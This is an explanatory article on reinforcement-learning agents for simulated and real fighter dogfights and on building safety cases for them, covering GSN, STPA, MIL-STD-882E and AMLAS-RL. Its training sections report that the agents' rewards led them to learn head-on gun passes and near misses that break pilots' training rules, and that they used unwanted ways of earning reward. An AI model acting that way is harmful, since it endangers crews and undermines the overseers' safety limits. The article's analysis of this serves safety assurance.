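# Learned agents for close-range air combat: building and judging the safety case

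## What a dogfight demands and what a safety case must show

A learned agent for air combat is software that has learned to fly a fighter aircraft, mostly by trial and error in a simulator. Older autopilots follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. In August 2020, one learned agent beat an expert F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran those trials as a forerunner to its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). By 2023, ACE agents were flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a crewed F-16 over California, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

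What we can conclude from a 5–0 score depends on what a dogfight is and how the agent became good at it. The score alone is not enough to decide whether anyone should let such an agent fly near other aircraft, let alone carry weapons.

### The fight, from approach to shot

Within visual range (WVR) combat is air combat close enough for the pilots to see each other. It usually starts with two aircraft flying towards each other, neither with an advantage. The moment they pass is called the merge. Unless one has scored a hit on the way in, each pilot now has the enemy behind and must turn to point the aircraft's nose, and so its weapons, at the enemy again.

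If both aircraft make that turn towards the same side of the sky, they fly round a single circle and soon face each other again. The aircraft with the smaller turning radius gets its nose on target first. If each turns across the other's tail, they chase each other round two circles, and the aircraft with the higher turn rate, measured in degrees per second, has the advantage. The Aviationist's *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (2020) describes these as the two basic forms of the fight and says that pilots switch between them continually.

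Both forms are contests for an area behind the opponent that US Navy student pilots learn to call the control zone. CNATRA's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), the Navy air training command's manual for its T-45 jet trainer, describes it as a cone that runs from 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender, 20 degrees wide at the near end and 40 at the far end. An attacker who arrives there with range, angle and closing speed under control has an advantage that the defender cannot take away. The defender cannot turn inside its own tightest circle (a radius of about 3,000 feet for the T-45), so for the moment it cannot threaten an attacker who is inside that circle. Its best hope is that the attacker comes in too fast, overshoots and ends up in front.

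The attacker shoots with a gun or a short-range missile. In training, CNATRA counts a gun kill when the attacker has held the sight on the target for a total of one second, or has made two good "snap" shots as the target crossed the sight. The weapons engagement zone (WEZ) is the region of range and angle in which a weapon counts as able to hit. The organisers of the 2020 trials used a simple WEZ. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), which describes the agent that finished second, gives its dimensions. The target had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone with an aperture of 2 degrees, projecting from the attacker's nose. The cone is only about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet.

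### Speed, height and turn as currency

A pilot pays for every hard turn. Engineers keep the account with a quantity known as specific energy, which adds height and speed together in units of height:

E = h + v²/2g

Here h is height, v is true airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The speed term is about 9,000 feet at 450 knots and about 4,000 feet at 300 knots, so a pilot who slows from 450 to 300 knots to tighten a turn loses the equivalent of about 5,000 feet of height. Thrust increases the total, but drag reduces it, and drag rises steeply when the aircraft turns hard.

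According to The Aviationist, an F-16 at about 430 to 450 knots can turn at 20 degrees per second, but it can hold that speed and rate only by losing some 800 feet of height every second. A full circle would take 18 seconds and lose 14,400 feet. Without losing speed or height, the aircraft can turn at about 14 degrees per second, which makes a circle of about 26 seconds. Pilots therefore use the faster turn early, while they have height to lose, and settle for the sustainable one once they run out.

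Gravity also affects how quickly an aircraft can turn. CNATRA gives the example of a loop flown at a constant 4 g. At the bottom, where lift must also work against the aircraft's weight, only 3 g goes into turning. At the top, where the aircraft is upside down and its weight helps, the figure is 5 g. This is one reason dogfights are as much vertical as horizontal, and it is also why the ground matters so much. Training fights have a "hard deck", a height that stands in for the ground, and CNATRA teaches a rule of thumb for approaching it: no more than 50 degrees nose-down at 5,000 feet above the deck, 40 degrees at 4,000, and so on to 10 degrees at 1,000. A human pilot applies this rule while straining against several times their body weight and looking back over a shoulder. Software does not tire, but the aircraft it flies is still limited by its wings and must still avoid the ground.

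In beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, crews find their opponents with radar and other sensors and fire long-range missiles at aircraft they may never see. Much of the difficulty is working out who is out there, how reliable that information is and when to shoot. In a dogfight, by contrast, pilots can see their opponent, and a bad turn puts them at a disadvantage within seconds.

### How software learns to do this

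DeMay and colleagues built the arena for the 2020 trials at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, along with opponents for the competitors to practise against. Some of these opponents followed scripted rules, such as slowing sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, to make the enemy overshoot. An engineer can find such a rule in the code, read it and argue about it.

A learned agent contains no such line. Its behaviour comes from a policy, a function that takes a description of the situation and returns a control command. Pope and colleagues explain that in the trials, the description covered the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and the command set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator accepted a new command 50 times per simulated second. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable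 values.

Reinforcement learning is the method that sets those values. The agent starts with a poor policy, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Over many repetitions it searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

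The r terms are the rewards at successive moments, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. In supervised learning, a person labels the examples with the right answers. This agent gets no such labels, so it has to try actions whose value it does not know, at the risk of doing worse, to find better ones. This would be ruinous with real jets, but it is practical in a simulator that runs faster than real time and can be restarted after a crash.

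In the trials, the basic reward was for damage. An agent earned it only while its opponent was inside the WEZ, at a rate that rose from zero at 3,000 feet to a maximum at 500 feet. Pope and colleagues point out that the simulator gave no reward for flying smoothly or even for getting close, so an untrained agent might never score, and their team added rewards of its own. This matters for safety because the policy learned only from the reward and the simulator. If neither penalizes passing too near another aircraft, nothing in training discourages the policy from doing so.

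*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) compares rule-based and learned software from the tester's side. Javorsek, an Air Force officer, was ACE's programme manager when DARPA launched it. Rule-based systems are predictable and easy to explain but produce no new tactics, whereas agents that use reinforcement learning from end to end may produce many but are hard to explain. Engineers can verify hand-written rules against a specification without much trouble, but they cannot foresee every situation in which the rules will prove inadequate. A learned policy practises the task itself during training, but verifying it has no obvious end.

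### Why DARPA began here, and whether it matters

DARPA chose the dogfight as a test problem, although it wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that dogfights "should be rare in the future". A dogfight has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and limits imposed by the physics of the aircraft. It is also hard to fly, because small differences in timing or angle can change the result. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land, and instructors use it to judge whether they can trust a student with anything harder. DARPA hoped that pilots would come to trust software in the same way. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flew the X-62A, similarly calls dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that testing of such systems in the air could start, in Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce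 breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

Sceptics answer that dogfighting may be a convenient problem without being an important one. If long-range missiles now make most of the kills, an agent that excels at turning fights has a skill its side will seldom need. DARPA's own forecast gives them some support. CNATRA, however, teaches its students that most air battles have historically been fought and won within visual range. It says this could happen again despite better missiles, because of electronic attack, rules of engagement that forbid a long-range shot, a switch in the wrong position or a moment's inattention.

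The two positions are less opposed than they look, since one is a forecast and the other a reading of the past. Neither comes with a count of kills by range, and a manual that teaches dogfighting has an obvious interest in the subject. The sceptics' more useful point concerns what carries over. The agents of 2020 had perfect information about their opponent, which DeMay and colleagues list among the unrealistic features of the trials, and imperfect information is much of what makes long-range combat difficult. Skill in the one is therefore weak evidence of skill in the other. The question is now a practical one: Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. (CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed ones.)

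### The argument an approval needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes its definition from the British Defence Standard 00-056, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application and environment. The UK's military aviation rule *RA1205* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register. The case should contain one or more claims, an explicit argument and a supporting body of evidence. The accompanying manual, *MASSC*, distinguishes the case from the safety case report, which summarises it.

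A test report covers less than a safety case. It records what happened on certain days with a certain version of the software. Kohler, for example, reports that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A, who could disengage the agent at any moment, never had to do so during the dogfights. That is good evidence, but a safety case must also argue from the evidence to a specific claim. If the claim is that the agent will stay above 5,000 feet in practice fights against a single F-16, the argument must explain why the test flights resemble future flights, what happens if the agent descends toward that limit, and whether the claim still holds without a safety pilot aboard. If the argument relies on run time assurance, a simpler system that overrides the agent at a limit, that system needs its own evidence.

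The British definition covers only safety. A commander who intends to send the agent into combat also needs separate evidence on its performance and on the use of force.

Flight safety concerns whether the aircraft will avoid the ground, other aircraft and damage to itself. CNATRA's training rules for pilots, for example, require 500 feet between aircraft at all times and forbid gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. Attackers must break off a gun run at 1,000 feet, and the fight must stop when anyone loses track of the situation.

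Performance is how well the agent fights an enemy it has not met. An agent can satisfy every rule of flight safety and still be useless in a fight. For example, the Johns Hopkins laboratory built an agent named "Zombie" to check that the simulator worked. It flew straight and level at a fixed speed and did not react to its opponent. Started at a safe height, Zombie would never break a height limit, but it would lose to any opponent that could aim.

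The winner of the 2020 trials, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, had the opposite fault. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success largely to accurate gun attacks from the front, with quick kills at the merge. Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that human pilots who watched said its near head-on passes would break the rules of real training. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told the outlet that the agent would take a 51% chance of a kill going into a neutral merge, and that the company could adjust it to give more weight to its own safety. It probably could, but the agent that flew those passes set the 5–0 record, and a more cautious version would need its own test results.

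The last question is whether a weapon release is lawful and whether a human controls it. The 2020 trials provide no evidence either way, because no agent in them ever decided to fire. The simulator deducted health whenever the geometry was right, whoever the target was. DARPA's *ACE* describes a scheme in which a human may choose the overall strategy, the targets and the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvring. In principle, this leaves the decision to kill with a person. But the sight may cross the target for a second or less, so the safety case must still show that the person has time to make that decision.

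## Stating the claim and finding the hazards

A safety case starts from a claim specific enough to be wrong. For a learned agent in a test programme, the claim might read:

> Version 7 of the agent is acceptably safe flying the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard, in practice dogfights against one crewed F-16 flown under training rules. This claim covers only daytime flights in clear weather, inside the assigned test range and above 5,000 feet, with simulated weapons.

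Each phrase in the claim limits what the engineers have to prove. "Version 7" excludes the agent produced by the next round of training. The F-16 pilot follows training rules, so the engineers don't have to consider an enemy who would risk a collision. The weapons exist only in software, so the claim does not cover the use of force. The use of force and fighting skill each need a separate top claim.

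### Drawing the argument

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way to diagram a safety argument so that a reader can see which evidence supports which claim. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements, shown here with entries for the sample case.

| Element | Shape | Example |
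|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The aircraft keeps at least 500 feet from its opponent |
| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Flight-test report on the collision override |
| Context | Rounded box | Opponent: one crewed F-16 under training rules |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The analysts have found every credible hazard |
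| Justification | Oval marked J | Navy training rules set the same 500-foot separation |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram must not contain loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim means that nobody has argued for it yet.

A goal should hold one proposition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* has the same rule, and the working group lists the "essay in the box" among common errors. The sample claim above makes this error. A shorter top goal would be "The agent is acceptably safe in practice dogfights", with the aircraft, opponent, airspace, weapons and supervision moved into context boxes. Context applies to everything beneath it, so every argument lower down can rely on the safety pilot, and a programme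 that later removes the pilot has to revisit all of them.

Under the top goal, a strategy of arguing over each hazard leads to four sub-claims:

- The aircraft keeps at least 500 feet from its opponent.
- The aircraft stays above 5,000 feet.
- The aircraft stays inside the test range.
- The aircraft's manoeuvres stay within what the airframe and the safety pilot can bear.

Each of these claims splits into smaller ones. The first might rest on one claim that the run time assurance system intervenes early enough, whatever the agent commands, and another that the position reports the system uses are accurate. The splitting stops when each claim is small enough for a test report or calibration record to support directly.

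All four sub-claims came from a list of hazards, and the argument depends on that list being complete. If the analysts missed a hazard, nothing in the diagram will show the omission.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Many hazard analyses look for parts that might break. A learned agent can fly into the ground with every part in working order, because its network computed exactly what training had set it to compute and the result was wrong for the situation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could create a hazard in any of four ways:

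- The controller gives the command in the wrong circumstances.
- The controller fails to give it when the situation demands it.
- The controller gives it too early or too late.
- The controller keeps it up for too long or too short a time.

Where the answer is yes, the analysts work out how this could happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) presents the first such analysis of a neural network working under run time assurance. The analysis covers a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which the network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead. The wingman would be the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard.

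They listed five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Six hazards could lead to these losses. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre violently enough to hurt the pilot or overstress the structure. It could also lose its test data or fail to carry out the planned operations. Losing test data matters because a crew would have to fly again to replace it, taking the same risks again.

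In the control diagram, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the run time assurance system, which alters any that would break the minimum separation or cross the range boundary. A selector then passes either the resulting commands or the safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. A separate envelope protection monitor tracks quantities such as load and angle of attack, and switches control to the pilot if one goes outside its limits. These five entries are shortened from the resulting tables.

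| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a move that breaks separation | Training took no account of safety constraints | Penalise violations in training, or train with run time assurance active |
| Run time assurance sends an unsafe command | It sends feet per second and the selector expects knots | Use the units and format the selector expects |
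| Run time assurance sends its correction too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| Run time assurance sends no correction | The crew switch it back on when the aircraft is already too close or out of bounds | Check for this and warn the crew first |
| The safety pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | End the test if this lasts too long |

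None of these five cases involves a broken part, and only the first concerns the network, so a team that examined only the learned component would miss the other four. The analysis also exposed a gap in the test procedure. Run time assurance can prevent a collision only if the wingman starts far enough from the lead, so Hobbs and colleagues added a check on the starting position before each test.

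They describe the requirements as early work, and they analysed a gentle test. The lead would fly a planned manoeuvre, a minimum altitude would rule out hitting the ground, and there would be no adversary.

### From formation flying to a dogfight

The difference in speed alone changes the analysis, because it leaves much less time to notice a problem. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the wingman to close at less than 10 feet per second between 300 and 100 feet from the lead, which allows at least 20 seconds. Two fighters approaching head-on, each at 450 knots, close at about 1,520 feet per second. They go from 3,000 feet apart, the outer edge of the weapons engagement zone in the 2020 trials, to the 500-foot separation limit in about 1.6 seconds.

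For a collision at the merge, the unsafe control action is a turn across the opponent's path when neither aircraft has room to avoid the other. An agent could learn to make that turn if its reward favours head-on gun shots, which the winning agent of 2020 favoured. In the formation test, the wingman could avoid the lead by relying on the lead's planned path, but an opponent in a dogfight tries to be unpredictable. Run time assurance should therefore be required to allow for any turn the F-16 can make, since a projection of its current path could be wrong within a second.

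Ground impact happens when the agent holds a nose-down turn too long. At 450 knots and 50 degrees nose-down, an aircraft loses about 580 feet every second. If an override waits until 5,000 feet to act, the aircraft will drop below the 5,000-foot limit before it can recover, so the override has to act at a greater height that depends on the speed and angle of the dive.

An agent chasing an opponent towards the boundary might fail to turn back and leave the range. This is likely if the agent's observations don't include the boundary, or if training doesn't penalise crossing it. The remedy is to add the boundary to the observations and penalise crossing it in training, with an override at the edge in case the agent crosses anyway.

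The hardest entry to adapt is the safety pilot losing consciousness when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Hobbs and colleagues include this in their list of common causes and note that a controller can stay inside its limits and still put the pilot under physical stress. They require pilots to check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect they are impaired, but a pilot who has blacked out cannot end the test.

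Other safeguards in the design depend on the pilot. The selector gives the pilot control if the signal from run time assurance disappears, and the envelope monitor does the same when the load is too high. In a dogfight, one hard pull could both trigger the monitor and make the pilot black out. A safety case for dogfighting therefore needs a limit on how hard and how suddenly the agent may pull while anyone is aboard, and a recovery that works without the pilot.

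### Rating the risk

US military programmes rate hazards under MIL-STD-882. The version in force is 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) as amended by Change 1 in September 2023. The amendments mainly concern harm to civilians and do not change the risk tables (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a successor, 882F, still needed approval. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in safety instructions dated 1 May.

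Analysts give each hazard a severity and a probability, then read the risk from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

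A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, so a collision between two fighters qualifies on both counts. A catastrophic hazard still rates as Medium risk when it is "Improbable", which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. It counts as eliminated only if the design makes it impossible. The Department of Defense does not accept training or warnings as ways to eliminate a hazard. An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

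Severity is the easy half. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures among similar pumps, but the Department concedes that finding the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best". A trained policy adds a further problem. If it runs without added randomness, it gives the same command whenever it receives the same inputs, so the chance of an accident depends on which situations it meets:

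P(collision) = Σ P(situation) × P(collision | situation)

The sum runs over all the situations that could arise, and in a dogfight the opponent helps to choose them. A pilot who discovers that the agent misjudges one kind of merge can produce that merge repeatedly, and a collision rate measured against other pilots will then be far too low.

The Department judges software by the severity of the hazard and by how much control the software has. The first of its five control categories covers software that nothing can stop in time, and the second covers software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. When the hazard is catastrophic, both categories require the strictest level of work, which is analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. A programme that does not do this work must record the software's contribution to risk as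 High.

Code analysis helps little here, because an engineer could check every line of a neural network's code without learning how the agent behaves at the merge. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, pointed out that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning.

There is also a more conservative method. A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of the separate failures behind an accident. A speaker at an earlier NDIA conference quoted the US military's software safety handbook, under which engineers must give a software error a probability of 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. For the agent, the calculation is:

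P(collision) ≤ P(dangerous command) × P(safeguards fail | dangerous command)

With the first term set to 1, the safety argument depends entirely on the safeguards. This suits a design with run time assurance, because engineers can analyse a simple override far more thoroughly than a neural network. But the second term is conditional on the dangerous command. If that command is a pull that also makes the pilot black out, the pilot's usual reliability can't be used to calculate the second term.

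### Evidence for the learned part

Even with a strong override, the safety case needs evidence about the policy. An agent that keeps triggering the override will spoil the tests, and it will expose any weakness in the override far more often than a well-behaved agent would.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York (2021), sets out a method for collecting this evidence. Its six stages run alongside development, and a team may have to repeat them. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument that uses it. The original method was for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), adapts it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

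| Stage | Evidence required | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on the system and where it will operate | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can build to | They cover sequences of actions as well as single outputs |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, their justification and the datasets | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the datasets |
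| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests look for unsafe situations and for unwanted ways of earning reward |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log records the steps that led to each failure |

The third stage needed the most work because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it acts, and a different policy would produce different data. A reviewer has no fixed dataset to inspect, unlike a set of labelled photographs, which can be checked for enough taken at night. Imrie and colleagues keep the original four tests of data quality but apply them to the simulator and the training plan. In a dogfight, accuracy would mean that the simulated F-16 loses speed in a turn as the real one does. Relevance would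 mean that the agent receives position reports with realistic errors and delays. Completeness would cover the range of heights, speeds and opponents, and balance would require enough practice at rare events, such as an opponent who turns into the agent at the merge.

The fit is still imperfect because stages 3 and 4 overlap. Developers choose the reward function in stage 4, but it affects which situations the agent explores, which changes the data the team assessed in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

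The demonstration uses a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal. The vehicle must succeed on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 random trials and then passed the vehicle to a separate verification team, which ran 500 more. This team also ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, a test the developers had not seen.

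| Result | Required | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and that its developers should return to stage 3. The result for unsafe zones supports their conclusion. The success rates are less clear, because chance alone could move a result from 250 trials by about six percentage points either way. The passes are uncertain for the same reason. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of about three points, so it does not establish a true rate of at least 60%. Also, the requirement for unsafe zones limits every mission, but the evidence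 is an average, and an average of 15.5 is compatible with many missions above 20.

The example shows the value of hidden tests that target a weak spot. It provides less evidence that the method would work for air combat, because the obstacle was not controlled by an opponent trying to hit the vehicle.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Leveson and other critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear results in its favour. A well-drawn diagram can add to the problem by making a weak argument look orderly. In a flight programme, there is considerable pressure to conclude that the system is safe, because the people who write the safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to fly.

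Imrie and colleagues' paper shows how easily errors survive in a careful structure. In the printed formulas, the check that the vehicle reaches its goal refers to the collision state. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would earn the vehicle ten points. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the reported results make sense, but a reader who expected the example to succeed could miss both.

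The SCSC working group accepts part of the objection. It states that GSN only records an argument and cannot establish that the argument is true, and that critical review is essential while people write, approve and maintain a case. The 2021 version of GSN added notation for attaching challenges to a claim. A reviewer of the sample case could attach this challenge to the sub-claim about the airframe and the pilot: "The manoeuvre that trips the envelope monitor may also make the safety pilot black out." The authors would then have to answer it with evidence or change the design.

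This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on who does the reviewing. The notation provides a place to record a challenge, but someone still has to think of one. STPA helps because its analysts start with losses and look for ways they could happen. AMLAS-RL also helps, because it gives verification to a separate team whose plan the developers cannot see. Both offer little protection if the reviewers report to a manager who has already set the date of the first flight.

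## Training an agent to dogfight

Under AMLAS-RL, developers record the reward function and the training plan. For air combat, the fullest public record of this kind is Pope and colleagues' account of PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It gives the agent's inputs, its reward formulas and many of its training settings, which is enough to trace some of the agent's behavior in the final to specific choices by its developers.

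### The simulated fight

PHANG-MAN learned in a simulator built on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. JSBSim's F-16 can move along three axes and rotate about all three. The agent set the aircraft's controls directly, 50 times per simulated second. Most earlier agents either chose from predefined manoeuvres or flew in much cruder simulators.

The agent had perfect information about its opponent, with no sensor noise. Its inputs included the opponent's angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, which a pilot has to guess from the look of the other aircraft. The simulator thus removed the difficulty of perceiving what the adversary is doing, which Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News is the hardest part of a dogfight. Lee said pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the adversary's lift because these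 reveal its next move.

Each aircraft started a fight with a health of 1 and lost health while it was inside the other's weapons engagement zone. At a distance of d feet, the rule was:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500, for d between 500 and 3,000

At 1,500 feet this gives 0.6 per second, so an attacker needed about 1.7 seconds of steady aim to destroy an undamaged opponent. It took 5 seconds at 2,500 feet and 1 second at 500 feet. The attacker did no damage outside that range or outside the 2-degree cone. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below a hard deck of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

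This rule rewards head-on attacks. Two F-16s flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at about 1,520 feet per second. If one holds perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 500, the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The pass lasts 1.6 seconds, so the total damage is about 0.8, most of the opponent's health. Navy training rules require breaking off at 1,000 feet, which would cut the total to about 0.5. They also forbid gun attacks from ahead, so an agent can score higher here by breaking both rules.

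### How soft actor-critic works

The Lockheed team used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible command in a given situation. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a command.

The critic matters because a command often causes trouble only some time later. An F-16 at 3,000 feet that is descending at 580 feet per second has not yet broken any limit, and its immediate reward may not be low. In about three seconds it will reach 1,300 feet, where PHANG-MAN's penalty for low flying begins. The critic learns from stored experience of such dives to give them a low value, and the algorithm then makes the actor less likely to choose them.

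The word "soft" refers to the objective:

maximise over π: Σ E[ rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, sₜ is the situation and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy π spreads its choices. The number α sets how much the entropy counts relative to the reward. Without the second term, an agent could settle on the first manoeuvre that earned any reward. The term keeps the agent trying alternatives that look about equally good, while still letting it narrow its choice where one command clearly earns more.

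The full algorithm also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. At 50 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and a penalty three seconds away for 22%. Half of a sustained F-16 circle takes about 13 seconds, and a reward or penalty that far ahead counts for less than 0.2%. Training therefore gives the policy very little incentive to set up an advantage half a turn in advance.

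### Three policies and a selector

PHANG-MAN has three policies that can each fight a whole engagement alone. One tries to reach the control zone behind the opponent and stay there. The other two, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, concentrate on aiming. A fourth network, the policy selector, chooses which of the three flies the aircraft ten times a second. Because the selector makes decisions less often than the policies do, the same discount reduces its future rewards more slowly over time, and a reward 13 seconds away still counts for about 27% of its full value.

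Training each of the three flying policies took up to a month on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards. The team then froze the policies and trained the selector for up to a week. Freezing them made the selector's task easier, because the skills it was learning to combine did not change while it trained. It also let the team examine each policy separately and reuse it in later versions.

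The policies differ mainly in their rewards. The simulator's own reward, given for damage, was too rare to learn from, so the team added terms based on pilots' advice. Adding such terms is called reward shaping.

| Reward or penalty | Control zone policy | Both shooters | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pointing at the opponent from behind it | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for pointing away from the opponent, from any side | No | Yes | Yes |
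| Reward for closing in from behind | Yes | No | No |
| Reward for holding the opponent in the gun cone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for being in the opponent's gun cone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close from behind | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows explain the head-on attacks. An agent pointing straight at its opponent gets about +1 from the control zone policy's position term if it is directly behind, and about −1 if it is directly in front. The shooters have this term instead:

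−(θ/180)^(4/9)

The angle θ, in degrees, runs from the agent's nose to the opponent. The term is zero, its best value, whenever the nose points at the opponent, whichever way the opponent is facing. The exponent makes the last few degrees of aim matter more. Cutting the error from 18 degrees to 1.8 gains 0.23, compared with 0.09 if the penalty were proportional to the angle. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. To get head-on attacks, the team only had to leave out the term that discouraged them.

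The last row matters most for a claim about separation. Only one of the four networks was penalized for being close to the opponent, and only when it was behind the opponent, to prevent an overshoot. None was penalized for a nose-to-nose near miss, and the published rules do not list a collision among the ways to lose. This training could not support the sub-claim that the aircraft keeps 500 feet from its opponent, so that sub-claim would have to rest entirely on run time assurance.

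DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour the designer did not intend. The Johns Hopkins laboratory trained its own agents largely with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts easy and gets harder each time the agent wins often enough. It combined this with self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights earlier copies of itself. A good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary, but someone still has to choose the tasks, so a reviewer has to examine those choices too.

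A reviewer should also ask for the training code, because two of PHANG-MAN's printed formulas contradict the surrounding text. In the penalty for being in the opponent's sights, two minus signs cancel out, so the formula would reward the agent for being there. The closeness penalty, as printed, applies when the aircraft are far apart. An agent trained on these formulas is very unlikely to have reached the final, so the errors are probably only in the paper.

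### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams for the trials: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Their agents faced the laboratory's agents at events in November 2019 and January 2020. In November the learned agents could barely fly, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final. By January, pilots recognised basic fighter manoeuvres in the agents' flying.

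The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the teams fought the laboratory's agents, and on the second they fought each other, with 20 fights per pairing. The best four fought a knockout on the third day, with 20 fights per match, all from neutral starting positions. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora 17–2. Heron then beat PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's agent, 16–4 in the championship match.

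Most fights in the final ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange, often with Heron's agent low on health. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, PHANG-MAN tended to break off and seek a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

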